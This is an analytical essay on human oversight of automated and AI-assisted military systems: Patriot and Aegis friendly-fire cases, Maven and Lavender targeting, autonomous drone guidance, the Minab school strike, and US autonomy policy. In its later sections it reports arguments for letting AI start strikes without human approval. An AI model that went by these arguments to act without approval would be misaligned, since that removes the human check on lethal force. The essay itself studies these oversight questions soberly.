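U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes human factors: too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group, poor cohesion, and sailors who did not challenge a wrong decision firmly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

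The crew in this case did not know that the machine's data were incomplete. General advice to be wary of automation would have been hard to apply, because the crew needed to know which source had failed. An indicator showing when the IFF last worked properly would have been more useful.

### What the services changed

After the F/A-18 loss in 2003, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile may arrive before a distant commander can approve the shot. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came, so the war did not show what harm the restriction might have done.

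The Army added oversight to the steps leading to a launch. It also put similar incidents into its training and taught crews how to question the computer's labels. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But as of 2017, the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

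The British made changes to the aircraft. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. Neither measure depends on a Patriot crew noticing anything in the last minute.

After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. An officer quoted by TWZ said the IFF problem also affected other ships. If investigators had blamed only the captain, the IFF fault would have remained.

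### Why accident reports cannot give a failure rate

The 2003 shootdowns look common or extremely rare depending on what one counts them against:

| Compared with | Number | Share ending in the loss of a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | About 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Chances for a Patriot unit to observe a friendly aircraft | Millions | Less than 0.0002% |

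Even the first figure is very uncertain. If each engagement is treated as an independent test, two in 11 is compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

A designer would rather know how often crews stop the system when it labels a friendly aircraft as a threat, but a count of shootdowns doesn't show this. Suppose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in a war after the software mislabelled them. If the software mislabelled 100 friendly aircraft in total and crews corrected the other 98 labels, they caught 98 percent of the errors. If it mislabelled only those two, they caught none. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war, but nobody can calculate a rate from them.

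Researchers who study these accidents also work from cases selected because they went wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines human control through the Patriot incidents and the shooting down of three airliners. Researchers can learn from such cases how control breaks down. To find out which arrangements usually prevent a breakdown, they would also need cases in which the system made a similar labelling error and the crew held fire.

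Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a crew's decisions. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Once people know that the target was a friendly aircraft, the evidence for it stands out from everything else the crew had to attend to. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him, yet they also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Their standard is reasonable for deciding what a well-run ship should have done, but less useful for predicting what another captain would do with the same team and equipment.

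Hawley's explanation is less likely to be a product of hindsight, because he wrote a paper warning about automated air defence in 1992. A specialist on the Army's investigation told him it had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot in 2003. However, the 1992 version was unpublished, and general warnings about trust and training will fit many accidents. Hawley himself claims only that human-factors specialists can predict the kinds of error well. He says they are very poor at predicting when errors will happen, or how many.

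Operational tests could help supply the numbers, because the testers know what each track really is. Hawley reports that crews testing new Patriot software still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when a test departed from its script. If the Army published how many false labels crews faced in such tests and how many they caught, designers could estimate how much protection the human check provides. The tests would also need to include many hostile tracks, so that a crew could not get a perfect score by never firing.

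## AI-assisted targeting and the human approval step

Unlike an air-defence crew, which responds to whatever flies towards it, targeting staff look for things to attack, so software that finds targets faster also gives people more decisions to make. The usual safeguard is that a person must approve each strike. That person can catch an error only if the information in front of them shows it and they have time to notice.

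### From detection to strike

Armed forces divide the work differently, but a strike planned with AI passes through roughly these steps:

1. **Detection.** Software marks possible vehicles, launchers or buildings in images and compares them with other intelligence. An analyst checks what each object is.
2. **Nomination.** Software or staff propose some of these objects as targets and rank them. Staff check that each one serves the aims of the operation. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, this work could take hours in earlier conflicts, and software condensed much of it into minutes before the 2026 attack on Iran.
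3. **Weapon matching.** Software suggests a unit, a weapon and a route, and a planner chooses. In the Air Force's DASH trials, software wrote such plans in under a minute.
4. **Legal review.** A military lawyer considers whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Software can draft the justification. The US has published no figures on how long lawyers spend on each target.
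5. **Approval.** A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, authorises the strike. The time available ranges from days for a bridge to minutes for a mobile missile launcher.
6. **Strike.** A crew launches the weapon, which usually guides itself for at least part of the way.

People act at every step, but their checks may not be independent. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each independently miss 20 percent of errors, only 0.8 percent of errors get past all three. But if all three rely on the same outdated database entry, they may all miss the error.

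### Maven

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which is made by the software company Palantir and covers most of the steps above. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how US forces used the system in that war, based on a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use.

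In published figures, human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that analysts were correct 84 percent of the time, while Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in bad conditions. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, so the current software may do better. They also don't distinguish between missing a tank and labelling a bus as a tank, and only the second kind of error puts a wrong target in front of the approver. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for analysts working with Maven.

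In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco (2024) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between exercises and a war two decades earlier, and it measures how much work the staff did, not how many mistakes they made.

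Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Analysts are more accurate than Maven in the published figures, but the faster pace may leave them too little time to use that advantage.

### Lavender

The best-known account of hasty approval is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. The officers described a system called Lavender that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the officers, the army adopted the list widely after checking a sample and finding it about 90 percent accurate.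 One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the person was male.

The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria.

Both sides accept that the software exists and that analysts consulted it, but they disagree about how much checking the analysts did afterwards. Several officers gave Abraham similar accounts, which makes the reporting credible, but outsiders cannot verify anonymous testimony or estimate how common the 20-second check was. The army could settle much of the disagreement by releasing the time spent on each approval and the share of names that analysts rejected.

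If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 errors. A check that only confirms the person is male would leave every wrongly marked man on the list. Even if analysts did it perfectly, this check would be nearly useless because it does not test whether the person is a fighter. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

### Ukrainian drones that guide themselves to the target

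Ukraine's terminal guidance automates a different part of the task. An operator flies a small attack drone by video link, finds a target and locks on to it. Software then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone for the last stretch, where jamming or the terrain often breaks the link. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which nobody can call off the attack if the link is lost.

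*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the drone hit rate at 10 to 20 percent with manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous guidance. An operator needs an average of between six and seven drones per hit at a 15 percent hit rate, and one or two at 75 percent. These figures are claims from the field, and no published trial has had the same crews fly both kinds of drone under the same jamming. But an improvement is plausible because the software takes over when the operator often loses control.

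A hit rate measures whether the drone struck what the operator selected, so hitting an ambulance that the operator had locked on to by mistake would still count as a success. The operator still identifies the target, and the drone steers. Dividing a task into separate parts in this way did relatively well in the pooled experiments on generative AI. A drone that also chose its own target would need a separate test of how well it tells soldiers from civilians.

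### An AI tool that may have saved aircraft over Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In May, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that an AI tool in use since the first day had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

The tool moves intelligence about Iranian threats to the crews of drones and crewed aircraft. The intelligence is Top Secret and has to be converted to a lower classification before it can appear in a cockpit. Conley said this conversion would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes, but a team of nine used AI "bots" to do it in two to three seconds. The team was on the loop, meaning it supervised the process without handling each message.

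The claim about speed is easy to believe, and speed matters because a warning about a missile battery is of little use once a crew has flown past it. The claim about aircraft is harder to assess. Conley said the command had data but gave no number, and any number would depend on an estimate of how many aircraft Iran would have shot down without the tool. The command could support the claim by publishing how often crews changed course after a warning and how often the threat was real.

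This is also weak evidence for automating strikes, because the tool does not select anyone to attack. If it sends a false warning, a crew takes an unnecessary detour. It could also make a more serious error, such as releasing a secret or omitting a threat.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the same war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Officials cited by Bloomberg said 123 children were killed, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school stood on land that had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

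The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to people briefed on the investigation, officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. KEYT reports that Central Command received the findings of a further investigation in April. The Pentagon had not released them when the Associated Press published its own reconstruction in July (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026)), so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

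NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises Bloomberg's reporting, which drew on commercial satellite images and interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2017, the school had walls and entrances separating it from the base, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. Some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

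Several people could still have caught the error. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and officials told Bloomberg that no one from those teams reviewed the site.

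AI's role is less certain. In Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials say some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

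The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish critics' accusation that AI chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions about what to attack. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attribute the strike to human error.

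The accounts can both be true if staff wrongly thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence. The software would not have malfunctioned, but the function allocation between people and software would have contributed to the error, because nobody had the task of checking. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

We cannot tell whether staff without Maven would have spotted the school. The US made serious targeting errors before it used AI on this scale. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 US strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed 10 civilians. To find out whether Maven makes such errors more or less common, the Pentagon would have to compare the share of wrong targets on lists prepared with and without it.

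### How many errors an approver could catch

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One person approving them all without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. There were presumably many reviewers, and they did some of the work before the war began, but their number is not public.

An invented example shows how much time matters. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. The records available to the reviewer contain evidence against 40 of the wrong targets, and nothing against the other 10. Suppose also that finding the evidence takes an average of five minutes' searching, and that the chance of finding it is the same in every minute. A reviewer who spends t minutes on each target then catches this share of the 40:

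1 − e^(−t/5)

| Targets per reviewer per hour | Time for each | Errors caught | Errors left | Hours of work for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 seconds | 3 | 47 | 6 |
| 80 | 45 seconds | 6 | 44 | 13 |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 13 | 37 | 33 |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 35 | 15 | 167 |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 40 | 10 | 500 |

The top three rows use the reported pace of the Lavender check and of the officer with and without Maven. At those speeds, the reviewer in this example misses most of the errors. The real search time is unknown, but an armed force could measure it by planting known errors in practice lists. The table is also optimistic because it assumes that reviewers search for the whole time and recognise the evidence when they see it. Most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis in the space-capsule experiment did not recognise the evidence, although it was on their screens.

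Checking each of 1,000 targets for thirty minutes would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. That is a modest number of people for a campaign of this size, especially if software has freed hundreds of staff from compiling the lists. Most of this checking can also be done before a war, because buildings don't move. The school at Minab had been visible from above for years. For fixed targets, then, a shortage of time at the approval step results largely from decisions about staffing and schedules.

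More time does not help with the last 10 errors. A reviewer with only the main database would have found no evidence against the Minab target, but could have caught the error with a recent satellite image or access to the analysts' remarks from 2019. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any anomaly to a person, according to another Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The check would take seconds, and it follows the 1951 advice to let machines monitor people.

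Reviewers also hold back correct targets by mistake. If those with 30 minutes hold back 5 percent of the 950 correct targets, they delay 48 valid strikes to stop 40 wrong ones. A simple count of right and wrong decisions is a poor way to judge this kind of review. By that count the reviewers have made the list worse, even though the force can still attack a military building the next day and cannot undo a strike on a school.

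### Better decisions and legal responsibility

One reason to require human approval is that it may improve decisions. Whether it does depends on how many errors approvers catch and how much harm the delay does. If software became so accurate that approvers made more decisions worse than they improved, this reason would no longer apply.

The other reason to require human approval is that somebody should answer for a killing. The law of armed conflict places duties on people and states, including a duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and a court cannot punish software. This reason would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than any person.

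Legal responsibility does not necessarily require someone to approve every strike. A commander who sends out a weapon with limits on where, when and what it may attack has also made a decision for which a court can hold them responsible. Under the revised US targeting doctrine, commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever automated tools they use. But an officer who approves 80 targets an hour has little chance to exercise their formal responsibility. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

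The Minab case also shows how hard it can be to hold anyone accountable for a strike that people approved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that such a failure is not in itself a war crime and that intent and knowledge are very hard to establish. An approver who sincerely believed the database was accurate may have committed no crime. A UN-backed mission nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work.

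Crootof wants the Pentagon as an institution, rather than the AI, to take the blame. This fits the reported causes better than blaming one officer would, because leaving the databases unconnected and cutting the civilian-protection teams were decisions made above the level of the person who approved the strike.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. The weapons must also function as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow people to end an engagement, according to Senator Gallego's (2026) summary in a letter to the defence secretary. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from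 senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts certain defences that operators supervise, such as a ship's guns against incoming missiles.

Breaking Defense (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, confirmed when the revision came out that it bans no particular weapon. Lawfare reports that even people inside the department often believe it bans some weapons. Horowitz also co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments.

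"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning; according to the Congressional Research Service, the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. The phrase requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it by hand. A commander can therefore exercise judgment before launch by choosing an area and a type of target, and the weapon can make the final selection. This flexibility is reasonable because a ship's gun and a long-range drone need different rules, but it also makes the standard hard to enforce, since there is no minimum for the person's time, information or success rate. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

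The directive would not have prevented the Minab strike. It regulates weapons, and a Tomahawk missile aimed at coordinates chosen by people satisfies it. The reported failures occurred earlier, in the data and software that put the school on the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would bring tools such as Maven under the directive's testing requirements. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a narrower update of the existing definitions.

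The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version. Oliverio was still citing the 2023 text in mid-September. In his letter, Gallego asks what protections would remain if a revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

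Congress may write its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the numbers missing from accident reports. It still has to pass both chambers, and the House version is less specific.

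Rules also depend on staff to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but without monitoring the Pentagon cannot learn how often its approvers catch errors.

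### When speed might justify removing approval

The case for removing approval is strongest when waiting for it means losing the engagement. A missile may arrive before a person can respond, as the Patriot crews knew, and jamming may prevent a drone operator from responding at all. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 extends the argument to war in general. According to Bloomberg, it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's warning is about the future.

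Supporters of removing the human approval step can also argue that hurried approval achieves little. If a reviewer catches 3 errors in 50, removing the reviewer saves time and reduces accuracy only slightly.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the target. Let e be the share of engagements in which the software is wrong, c the share of those errors that the approver catches, and L the harm done by each. Let d be the share of valid engagements that fail because of the delay, and G the value of each. Approval is worth having if

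e × c × L > (1 − e) × d × G

Here are two invented cases:

| | Incoming missile | Fixed building |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrong (e) | 1% | 5% |
| Errors the approver catches (c) | 20% | 70% |
| Valid engagements lost to delay (d) | 30% | 0.1% |
| Approval is worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least | 150 times as bad as a lost engagement | 0.03 times as bad |

Human approval could easily cause more deaths than it prevents in the case of the missile, but for the building it is worth having on almost any view of civilian deaths. A single policy for "the speed of modern war" would treat the two cases the same way.

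Opponents of removing approval also doubt that the software is reliable enough. Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. This position led to a dispute with the Pentagon, and US forces used Anthropic's Claude model within Maven in Iran. The doctrine itself cautions against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Semafor notes that automation also increases the possible number of strikes, so a system with a lower error rate than people could still kill more civilians. For example, people who get 5 percent of 100 targets wrong make 5 errors, while software that gets 2 percent of 1,000 targets wrong makes 20.

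The argument from speed can also be self-fulfilling. An army that automates its strikes because its enemy might do so gives the enemy the same reason to automate, and both sides then have less time to notice a mistake. We have little evidence yet on how strong this effect is, but it is a reason to limit automatic fire to defence against incoming weapons, where the enemy's attack already determines how much time there is to respond.

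For other tasks, an armed force could remove human approval one function at a time, after measuring how the software performs under supervision. US Army Cyber Command is trying something similar with AI agents on its networks. People currently watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a board decides which tasks an agent may later do alone (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Network agents produce many results that people can check within days. After an air strike, the attacker may not find out for months who was in the building, so a similar board for targeting would have far less evidence.
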